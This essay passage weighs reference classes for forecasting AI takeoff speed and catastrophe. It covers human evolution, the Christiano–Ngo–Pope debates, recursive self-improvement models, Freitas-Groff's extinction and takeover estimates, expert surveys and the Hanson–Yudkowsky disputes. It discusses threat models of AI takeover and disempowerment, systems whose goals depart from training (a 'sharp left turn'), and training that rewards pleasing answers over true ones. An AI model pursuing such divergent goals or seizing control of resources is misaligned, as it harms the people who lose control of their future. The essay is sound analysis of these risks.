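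Human evolution suggests that the returns need not shrink quickly. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same large-scale anatomy, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. By Yudkowsky's dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from there to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

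Yudkowsky agrees that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, but argues that this can't have hidden much of an increase in difficulty. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone in a population of N, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance would be 0.06% and the spread would take 87,500 generations, or 1.75 million years at 20 years per generation, which is nearly the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. Mutations that improved the brain must therefore have kept bringing fairly large advantages.

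The growth in brain size supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy it used, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient.

These points count against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more effort. They don't supply a growth rate for AI, and Yudkowsky says brain sizes reveal very little about the numbers. His prediction of very fast growth also depends on the claim that an AI system could rewrite its software and move to more computers, whereas humans could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or redesign their neurons. That may be true, but human evolution contains no example of this kind of self-improvement.

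### What natural selection was selecting for

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains the human leap differently. Richard Ngo's post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length and answers it. Christiano argues that being slightly better at making tools or passing on knowledge did little to help a chimpanzee survive and breed, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unselected for millions of years. When circumstances changed and the skills became an advantage, ability rose very fast. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so they should pick up such improvements as they become available, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Ngo notes that Christiano still expects AI to advance much faster than mainstream forecasters do.

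Ngo replies by asking why no other animal has a culture like ours. He gives a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not select for cultural skills directly. But he gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other mental and social skills are nearly human, and 15% to the possibility that culture is too complex for such an animal to acquire. Culture might become useful quite abruptly. For example, if each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes along a chain of about 10 learners before someone gets it wrong, and at 95% the chain doubles to about 20. On this account, the leap came from the nature of culture, and AI could make a similar leap however carefully developers select for usefulness.

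In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Teaching someone to catch a fish is easier than teaching them to build a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

Ngo also doubts that AI developers will notice every simple improvement, since researchers dismissed neural networks for years. Developers also leave most of a modern system's design to a training process, and they may end up training for whatever is easiest to measure. He gives a 30% chance that they will continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements, and a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture.

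A commenter took Christiano's argument to require both and concluded that it was about 85% likely to be wrong. Ngo declined to go that far because the discussion had left out most of the relevant considerations. Other readers thought that a "yes" on chimpanzees would count against Christiano. A probability is best treated as a rough record of one person's opinion when readers can't agree which side it supports.

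The most persuasive defence of Christiano in the comments uses the example of a physics student who, after years of physics, needs abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. His ability in algebra jumps because he had been learning something else, not because he had overlooked algebra. On this view, it doesn't matter whether developers are cleverer than evolution, as long as they select for intelligence from the start.

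In Ngo's thought experiment, breeders spend many generations selecting the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would advance more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. Nobody will run this experiment, but AI development resembles it in one respect, since developers select for ability and keep records of the results.

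### Culture and the speed of learning

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that, on his reading of the research, language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not a new design. He said evidence of important differences in design between human and other primate brains could change his mind. If culture accounts for most of the leap in human abilities, a more intelligent machine might not repeat it, because humanity can start accumulating knowledge only once and has already done so.

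Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. People teach slowly, and most of what they know is lost when they die, while AI systems could copy themselves and pass on complete skills. Humans may therefore have realised only 1% of the benefit of sharing knowledge. He also gives the counterargument that the first 1% may have been worth the most. A thousand people who share a little might achieve more than a hundred million animals that share nothing, but a thousand minds that share perfectly might not outdo a hundred million people. He thinks the printing press is evidence against this, because its benefits seem to have been larger than those of writing or speech. He concludes that some large gains of this kind probably still lie ahead. That seems reasonable, but the human case can't show how large they are.

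Quintin Pope uses the cultural account to reject the whole comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (also posted as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general rise in an AI system's abilities that its developers' safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. The inputs are guesses, but culture would still be much faster even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

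Pope argues that AI training does not waste learning on the scale that evolution did. Developers don't train a system for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the next one. He compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to studying car safety at a company that used landmines as hubcaps.

Pope may have underestimated how much computing developers use outside their final training runs. He doubted that tuning GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had used as much computing as its final run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final runs. But nine to one is still far smaller than a billion to one, so his main point still holds.

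A better reply is that Pope has ruled out only one cause of sudden progress. He names two others: AI systems could do AI research, or they could collect new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to test in advance. He and Yudkowsky both discuss the first mechanism but disagree about how strong it is.

### Creatures that pursue other goals

Yudkowsky writes that whether a sudden gain in ability would be a disaster depends on the AI system's goals, and people often cite evolution again to argue that those goals could go wrong. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, which for most of the past tended to lead to surviving children. Many people now use contraception and pursue careers or hobbies instead of having more children, and John von Neumann,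 whom Yudkowsky treats as an example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

By analogy, developers might reward a system for doing what they want and produce one that has a different goal. That goal could lead to the intended behaviour during training but to different behaviour later, when the system is more capable or faces new situations.

Pope denies that human history is an example of this, because a woman born today learns her values from her own experiences, all of which take place in the modern world. In his view, ancient and modern people are more like two systems trained separately than like one system that changed its behaviour after release. He also argues that a mismatch was to be expected, because evolution produced a learner whose rewards did not refer to reproductive success, with no further intervention during its lifetime. He thinks the way people acquire values as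 they grow up is a much better guide to AI.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't remove all of the worry. A liking for sweetness helped people find nutritious food when sugar was scarce, and it helps much less in a supermarket. The genes behind that liking came from the earlier environment, even though each person learns for herself what to eat. Developers also use imperfect rewards, such as ratings from people who may prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Ngo makes a related point about abilities. Developers find it hard to specify what they want, so he thinks training could repeat some of evolution's mistakes for many of the same reasons.

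Pope is more optimistic about training. He lists eight methods for making AI models behave as intended and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the methods. This is encouraging, but human researchers made those advances one at a time, so his comparison is limited evidence about a much larger jump.

### What one case can support

Suppose a forecaster uses the emergence of human intelligence as her only case. Under the Jeffreys prior, her probability that the next such event will be sudden is 75% if she counts that case as a leap and 25% if she counts it as gradual. Under Laplace's rule, the figures are 67% and 33%. Either choice is defensible, and the argument about goals also depends on a choice that can be defended either way.

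| Claim | Reason to count the case as a "yes" | Reason to count it as a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability rose suddenly | Farming to spaceflight took roughly 10,000 years, after millions of years of stone tools | Brains had been growing for millions of years, and modern humans were foragers for most of their history |
| Goals departed from what evolution selected for | Many people choose to have few children or none | Eight billion people carry more copies of human genes than ever before |

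The prior matters just as much. A sceptic whose prior averages 1% and carries the weight of ten imaginary cases would estimate 10% after a "yes" and 0.9% after a "no". The same event can therefore lead to estimates from 0.9% to 75%, depending on the forecaster's prior and how she describes what happened.

The case is also subject to a selection effect. If intelligence had never evolved on Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so the fact that it did evolve is weak evidence that it was easy. Yudkowsky argues that this matters less for the last stretch, from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about as long on each lock, on average, even if one is normally ten times harder than another. Similarly, the very improbable steps towards intelligence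 should be spread fairly evenly across the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to fall within the few million years since *Australopithecus*. The reasoning depends on disputed assumptions about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but if it is right, the step from ape to human was probably about as easy as it looks.

A single case can prove that something is possible. Human evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence, and that going from an ape's abilities to a scientist's does not require a brain a hundred times larger.

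It can also help a forecaster choose between explanations if they made different predictions. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to the view that small improvements in the design of a mind often produce leaps, and suppose the human leap was certain if that view is true. If the leap otherwise had only a 10% chance, she should raise her 20% to 71%. But if Christiano is right about selection, the leap may have been likely anyway. If its chance was 80% instead of 10%, she should raise her 20% only to 24%. These figures are invented, but unlike the simple count, the result depends on what caused the leap, which people can investigate. Yudkowsky also recommends studying the underlying causes of growth instead of arguing from supposedly similar past events.

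### Steady progress and research feedback

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale, gives some idea of whether AI has advanced in leaps. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. The best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index so far therefore shows one marked acceleration followed by fairly steady progress.

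This steady rise in the score fits Christiano's expectation better than a sudden leap would. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an index of brain size among our ancestors would also have risen fairly smoothly, with no jump when farming or writing began. What AI systems can do in the world could still change abruptly while the score rises steadily.

Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself is a separate matter, and one on which evolution offers no direct precedent. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder, and they also make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems contribute more to research. The condition for a self-sustaining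 acceleration is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1,

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. If the direct effect were 0.3 and the product of the other two were 0.5, the total would be 0.8. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then speed up discovery by only 0.8%, and growth would gradually slow unless people added researchers or computers.

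Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI would pass the threshold for self-sustaining feedback if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. So the feedback doesn't yet seem strong enough, though they also find evidence that it has been getting stronger.

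The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The threshold depends partly on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly improvement for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these differ by a factor of about 1.8, slightly more than the factor of about 1.7 between 9% and 15%. Other things being equal, replacing one estimate with the other could close the gap or nearly double the threshold.

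Even above the threshold, an acceleration might not last. Suppose training requires two steps that each take 50 days, and AI learns to do one of them almost instantly. Training then takes half as long, and further improvements to that step save almost no time. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider that AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at other work. This would clearly differ from the human precedent, because human intelligence turned out to be useful for many things it had not evolved to do.

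*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the pace of progress is a poor sign of feedback. In its model, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. If companies share improvements, the whole field could become self-amplifying even when no company would be on its own. Researchers therefore have to measure the feedback directly, but AI companies hold much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of their research budgets that these companies spend running AI systems to help with research.

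## The probabilities of catastrophe that the classes imply

A forecaster who compares AI with the history of electricity will start with a lower probability of catastrophe than one who compares it with the history of mammoths. The size of the difference depends on the kind of catastrophe. In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff tried to combine figures from many such comparisons, which he believed nobody had done before for superhuman AI. He calls the result rough and non-academic and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. His essay won a second prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for essays about AI.

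He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now, with averages from about 16% to 26%. Most of the width of these ranges comes from a few choices about what to count and how to average.

### What the study measures

The study considers two outcomes: human extinction and what Freitas-Groff calls takeover, the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. A takeover in this sense need not disempower humans. Freitas-Groff told a reader that people might still decide what AI systems did with the resources, in which case AI would be extremely important but humans would keep their autonomy. He guessed very loosely that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future, which he chose as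 a midpoint between his results for extinction and takeover.

Two of his classes, past inventions and the arrival of more intelligent species, are familiar. He adds accidents involving AI so far, faulty products, and recognised extinction threats such as asteroids. For control of resources, he also uses governments and corporations, reasoning that a large organisation is in some sense more intelligent than any one person. The table gives his averages for extinction within fifty years.

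| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Faulty products | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI accidents so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Recognised extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

Some of these rows rest on very little evidence. For AI accidents, he fitted statistical curves to the deaths in a database of incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, but none of the curves passed a test of fit. The entries for faulty products run from nearly zero to 58.5%, the share of American car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, but a fault that leads to a recall is far less serious than one that kills everybody. He regards both classes as uninformative and gives them little weight. He gives the most weight to the species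 class, followed by recognised threats. Within each class, he starts with equal weights and reduces them where two entries measure much the same thing.

He leaves out contact between unequal societies. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous languages to measure what powerful organisations do to people, but dropped the idea because much of that loss came from assimilation, not death. The industrial revolution appears mainly as an example of how much an invention can transform the world. The study therefore offers little evidence about what happens to people when another group becomes much more powerful.

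Freitas-Groff gives each estimate for up to three periods: the first ten years of superhuman AI, the first fifty, and all time. The animal class is hard to fit to the shorter periods because humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the large mammals. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would be just as slow. Under that assumption, the risk from this class is roughly zero even over fifty years. He gives the other half to the assumption that the damage depends on how much computation has taken place. He estimates a 25% chance that AI would perform as much computation in its first ten years as all human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions, and treats this as certain within fifty. The fifty years begin when superhuman AI arrives, so they end by 2070, his headline date, only if it had arrived by 2020.

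### Dividing by the apes

His most important calculation starts with the loss of half of all large-mammal species after humans spread across the world. Humans are one of eight great ape species. The other seven are also intelligent by animal standards, and as far as he knows none of them has caused an extinction. He divides 50% by 8 to get 6.25%, the average share of species lost to the arrival of a great ape species. Dividing 50% by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%.

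The division makes sense for a forecaster who doesn't know whether AI would affect people as humans affected mammoths or as lemurs affected other species. But the argument from gorillas concerns a newcomer that surpasses every existing species, and only humans have done that. Someone who accepts this description of AI has no reason to divide by the species that stayed in the forest, so her starting point remains 50%. Without the division, the highest single figure in the study is 67%, the share of large-mammal genera that died out, which is four times the top of his headline range.

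A reader suggested that other kinds of human would be a closer comparison because they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and competed for the same food. Freitas-Groff concluded that modern humans might have caused the extinction of about 1 of 18 *Homo* species, leaving out those that disappeared partly by interbreeding, but he thought the evidence too unclear to use. One case in 18 gives a Jeffreys estimate of 7.9%, compared with 88% for the three kinds of human still alive when modern humans spread out of Africa. The 7.9% is low partly because many of the 18 species had died out before modern humans could have met them.

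### Counting threatening inventions

For past inventions, he picked from a timeline of historic inventions those he could imagine leading to something like extinction, and grouped them into ten distinct categories. None had caused human extinction. The Jeffreys formula then gives (0 + 0.5)/(10 + 1), or 4.5%, as the chance that the next such invention would cause human extinction within ten years. His fifty-year table has 5.0%, which corresponds to nine categories, presumably because one is too recent to have a fifty-year record.

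Counting individual inventions instead of categories gives a ten-year probability of about 0.5%, which implies a list of roughly 90 inventions. As with general-purpose technologies, lengthening the list is enough to lower the estimate.

He also asks how high the risk could have been without making humanity's survival surprising. If each of the ten categories had carried a 37% chance of extinction, humanity would have survived all ten only about 1% of the time (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). The record is therefore strong evidence against risks above about a third per category, but much weaker evidence against a risk of 10%, which humanity would have survived 35% of the time. Freitas-Groff would treat the 4.5% as something like an upper limit, since the calculation starts from even odds and ignores hundreds of thousands of years of earlier human survival.

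### Two ways of averaging

Using the same classes and the same fifty-year window, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75% with an arithmetic mean and 0.032% with a geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. For the geometric mean, he converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power of their weight, multiplies the results together and converts the product back into a probability. With two classes of equal weight, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two classes' odds.

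The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the high estimates, while a very low estimate can reduce the geometric mean almost without limit. The two classes he trusts most are more intelligent species, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69%, and recognised threats, with 0.0054%. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is 3.3%, and the geometric mean is 0.2%. If the threats were a thousand times less likely than he thinks, the arithmetic mean would still be 3.3%, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing to the sum. The geometric mean would fall to about 0.006%, because it depends on the product of the figures.

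The gap in his results is even larger because he takes geometric means twice, first within each class and then across the classes. In the species class, the geometric mean of many entries, including 50% for large mammals and 0.11% for an average primate, is 0.52%. Taking the geometric mean also lowers the estimate for recognised threats, to 0.00037%. The geometric mean of those two results is 0.014%.

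A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest figure. This is why the geometric mean for AI accidents is higher than the arithmetic mean, which is otherwise impossible for probabilities this small. One entry among the recognised threats, an upper limit on the yearly chance that the vacuum of space collapses, is 1 in 10^660. Weighted equally, it would have made the geometric mean for its class almost zero. The published mean is far higher, so his calculation must have treated that entry as a zero too.

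He follows Sevilla's 2021 recommendation to pool forecasts using the geometric mean of odds. That can be sensible when several people with different information are estimating the same quantity, but reference classes are more like rival accounts of what AI is. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the large mammals are the right comparison, and that the risk would then be 50%, her overall risk is at least 5%, however small the other figures are. An arithmetic mean never falls below that minimum, but a geometric mean can fall far below it. Given his inputs and weights, the 4% seems easier to defend than the 0.03%, though anyone who rejects the inputs can reject both.

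### Mistakes in the published figures

The study gives the fifty-year average for species as 6.69% in the summary but 8.24% in the section that derives it, and the ten-year and all-time averages differ between the two places by a similar proportion. Using the higher fifty-year figure would raise the overall arithmetic mean by less than 1.6 percentage points, so the discrepancy matters much less than the choice of average.

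The errors in the figures for control are more serious. Freitas-Groff reports an average of 30.5% and a minimum of 34.3% for AI's share of the economy within fifty years, but an average can't be lower than the minimum. The seven estimates he lists run from 52% to 69%, so the 16% arithmetic average across all the control classes is probably too low.

The geometric average of 26% for fifty years looks much too high, because it should fall between the averages for ten years (0.8%) and for all time (3.3%). Equal weights on his four classes would give 5%, and he says he gives the most weight to species, which have by far the lowest average. Leaving species out would give a figure close to 26%.

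His main qualitative finding still holds after these corrections. Even a few per cent is far above 0.03%, so on his figures AI would be much more likely to end up controlling a large share of the world's resources than to kill everyone. Whether this should worry anybody is less clear, because his measures of what organisations control include government spending, which is 44% of the American economy, and the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. Citizens of a democracy can vote their government out, so neither figure shows how often people lose control of their future to a more powerful agent.

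### The five classes side by side

The next table uses the counts for the five main classes instead of his averages. The figures for technologies and the industrial revolution are Jeffreys estimates, and the others are simple shares.

| Class | Extinction | Disempowerment | Mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies (12 cases) | 3.8% | 3.8% for humanity as a whole, 27% for some peoples | 35% |
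| Industrial revolution (with farming, 2 cases) | 17% | 50% or 83% for peoples who kept the older way of life | No usable rate |
| A more capable species | About 50% of large-mammal species, but under 2% of all mammal species since 1500 and 88% of Australia's large-mammal genera | About 95% of large mammals | About 95%, from the same count |
| Unequal societies | No usable rate | 77% in Asia and Africa, or 24% if only lasting displacement by settlers counts | No usable rate |
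| Human intelligence | No usable rate | No usable rate | No usable rate |

The cells are empty for different reasons. The list of colonised countries doesn't record which peoples died out. Epidemics and famines killed enormous numbers of people after contact, but the best-known cases are famous partly because so many died, so any rate calculated from them would be biased. Industrialisation came with crowded cities and colonial wars, and two transitions are too few to separate those harms from everything else happening at the time. Human intelligence arose through natural selection, which has no interests that a catastrophe could harm.

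*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a critique of such estimates, would in effect draw no probability from any of the classes. It rejects animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for extinction because they are too unlike AI.

Whether the classes disagree more about extinction or about disempowerment depends on how the gap is measured and what counts as disempowerment. If large mammals are used for the species count, the extinction rates run from 3.8% to 50%, a factor of 13. If it is enough for some peoples to lose control, and foreign rule counts as losing it, the disempowerment rates run from 27% to 95%. That is a smaller factor, 3.5, but a wider gap in percentage points. If humanity as a whole has to lose control, the figure for technologies drops to 3.8%, and the factor for disempowerment rises to 25.

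The rates are much more similar once technologies are excluded. In the other three classes with rates, an agent with its own aims arrived or grew much stronger: farmers, industrial states, human hunters, colonial powers. The weaker side usually lost control, in 50% to 95% of cases, unless only displacement by settlers counts as losing control. Whether the weaker side also died out varied far more. Many large mammals died out, but cattle became more numerous, and colonial powers often needed the people they ruled as workers and taxpayers.

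This difference makes sense because a newcomer can take control by winning only the conflicts it cares about, whereas extinction requires every member of the weaker group to die or stop reproducing. That may be difficult, and the newcomer may have no reason to attempt it. A forecaster who is sure that AI will be a powerful agent can get a high starting probability of disempowerment from any of these three classes, but her starting probability of extinction depends heavily on which one she picks. If she is unsure whether AI will be an agent, the classes also give different probabilities of disempowerment.

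### What forecasters say

Direct estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe give some idea of how far informed opinion departs from these rates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

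Those forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, questioned a panel of experts and superforecasters again in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

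Two other surveys ask about different outcomes. AI Impacts regularly asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports their estimate for a much smaller catastrophe if nobody introduces further safeguards.

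| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | The same | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
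| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Experts on AI risk, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years | 10% |

The tournament's medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, both fall inside the range of 0.03% to 4% that Freitas-Groff got by averaging. This only weakly supports his method, because a range that wide would contain most answers. Both medians are far below the 50% for large mammals. Some people who build AI are much more worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

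The researchers' 10% covers both extinction and disempowerment, so it needs more careful handling. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "p(doom)", the popular name for such numbers, is ambiguous in the same way, since some people mean only extinction and others include other disasters. In the table of classes, disempowerment is usually several times as common as extinction, so comparing the researchers' answer with an extinction rate could be badly misleading. The 77% for Asia and Africa measures something more similar. It is much higher than 10%, partly because it describes what happened after a stronger power had arrived, whereas the researchers had to allow for the possibility that AI never becomes one.

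The median answer doubled from 5% in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% by December 2024, so the median may exaggerate the growth in researchers' concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the earlier figures, and the question that produced them, from the 2023 round's paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People tend to answer in round numbers, and Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers answered 10% or more when the survey's three versions of the question are combined. With the sample divided so evenly, a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

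The estimates also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey's organisers think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience's median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, but these people had chosen to attend an event about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models. The result matches the researchers' latest median, but it adds little independent evidence because the models learned from human writing.

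The panel's median expert puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel say faster progress would leave less time for laws and institutions to adapt. For a much smaller event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gives 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters were the less worried group in 2022, so the two groups may disagree mostly about whether AI could do harm on an enormous scale, not about whether it will do serious harm.

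*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examines that disagreement more closely. It describes discussions among 22 people, about half chosen because they were worried about AI and the rest because they were not. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%, so averaging people's forecasts raises the same difficulty as averaging classes. When the groups considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, their forecasts were much closer, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

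## Reference class tennis: how the dispute runs and why it stalls

Anyone who averages several reference classes still has to decide which ones to include. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2005, 2008 and 2010 about how to choose, and later disputes about AI have mostly repeated their arguments. Yudkowsky calls the result "reference class tennis". One person proposes a class, the other answers with a class that supports a different conclusion, and they have no agreed way to decide which class is better.

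### A class for events without precedent

The 2005 exchange, on an email list, was about when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that no past situation was similar enough to support an outside view. He wanted cases that were close to independent draws from one unchanging source, like rolls of the same die. He called anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to pick analogies once they know what answer they want.

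Hanson proposed a class anyway, made up of past predictions of events that the predictors said were unlike anything else. A researcher could count how many of these predictions came true and record how long the events took to happen. Even someone who knew nothing else about AI would then have a rough estimate of whether and when predictions about it would come true.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody kept a list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the successes or failures that supported her point. He asked why Hanson didn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. Kahneman's curriculum team didn't have this problem, because its class was obvious and an expert could say what had happened to earlier teams.

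Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious because he expected people to twist any list of criteria to fit the classes they liked. He may be right, but without criteria, two people who find different classes obvious have no way to continue the argument. First impressions aren't reliable either, as Lovallo and Kahneman's example of the olefin plant showed.

Hanson (2005) answered within three hours in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important problems as unique even when they have information that could support an outside view. He added that simple statistical models often predict better than human intuition, so even a crude outside view should usually be an improvement. But researchers learned this by testing the models on many cases with known outcomes, such as patients and students. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about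 whether anyone had comparable information about AI.

### The 2008 debate over abstractions

They returned to the subject in November 2008, in a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that the outside view works for ordinary projects, because earlier projects had similar causes and people are too optimistic about their own. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket without any earlier Moon rockets, because they could predict each part of the problem precisely. AI seemed to him to fit neither case. He argued that when the underlying causes change, the most anyone can do is think about the new causes and draw loose conclusions without numbers, which he called the weak inside view.

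His example was Moore's law, the decades-long trend of rapid growth in computing power, which human engineers produced. If better minds running a million times as fast took over their work, he would expect progress to speed up and would not trust an extrapolation from the old data. He wondered how often this kind of reasoning had beaten simple extrapolation in the past but couldn't think of a case that would test it, so he could not point to a track record for the method he recommended for AI.

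Hanson told Yudkowsky that he saw a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He also thought they agreed that long-term trends are suggestive but not strong evidence. He thought they disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

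Hanson traced this gap to the abstractions each of them relied on, meaning the general categories, such as "growth" or "intelligence", under which they grouped different things. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applies the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has nearly finished the argument by doing so. He contrasted two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock: noting that other people who drank it died, and working out what the poison does to his nerves and muscles. The second method would support the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

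Hanson answered that his abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's own favourite category, the "optimization process", was also very broad. It groups natural selection, human engineers and AI together before the argument begins. The long record of growth economics is an advantage for Hanson, but most of it comes from economies in which people did the thinking, and Yudkowsky expected AI to change that.

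### The bear and the Singularity

The phrase "reference class tennis" goes back at least to the comments on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous taw (2009). The post was about whom to believe on politically contested science. Scientists who warn of a disaster belong with experts speaking about their own field, who are usually right, but also with past prophets of doom, whom taw considered almost always wrong. Yudkowsky commented that many disputes end in this kind of tennis. He suspected that people's beliefs come partly from intuitions they can't explain, so they point to cases that look similar. He preferred to stop comparing and study the causes at work in the case itself.

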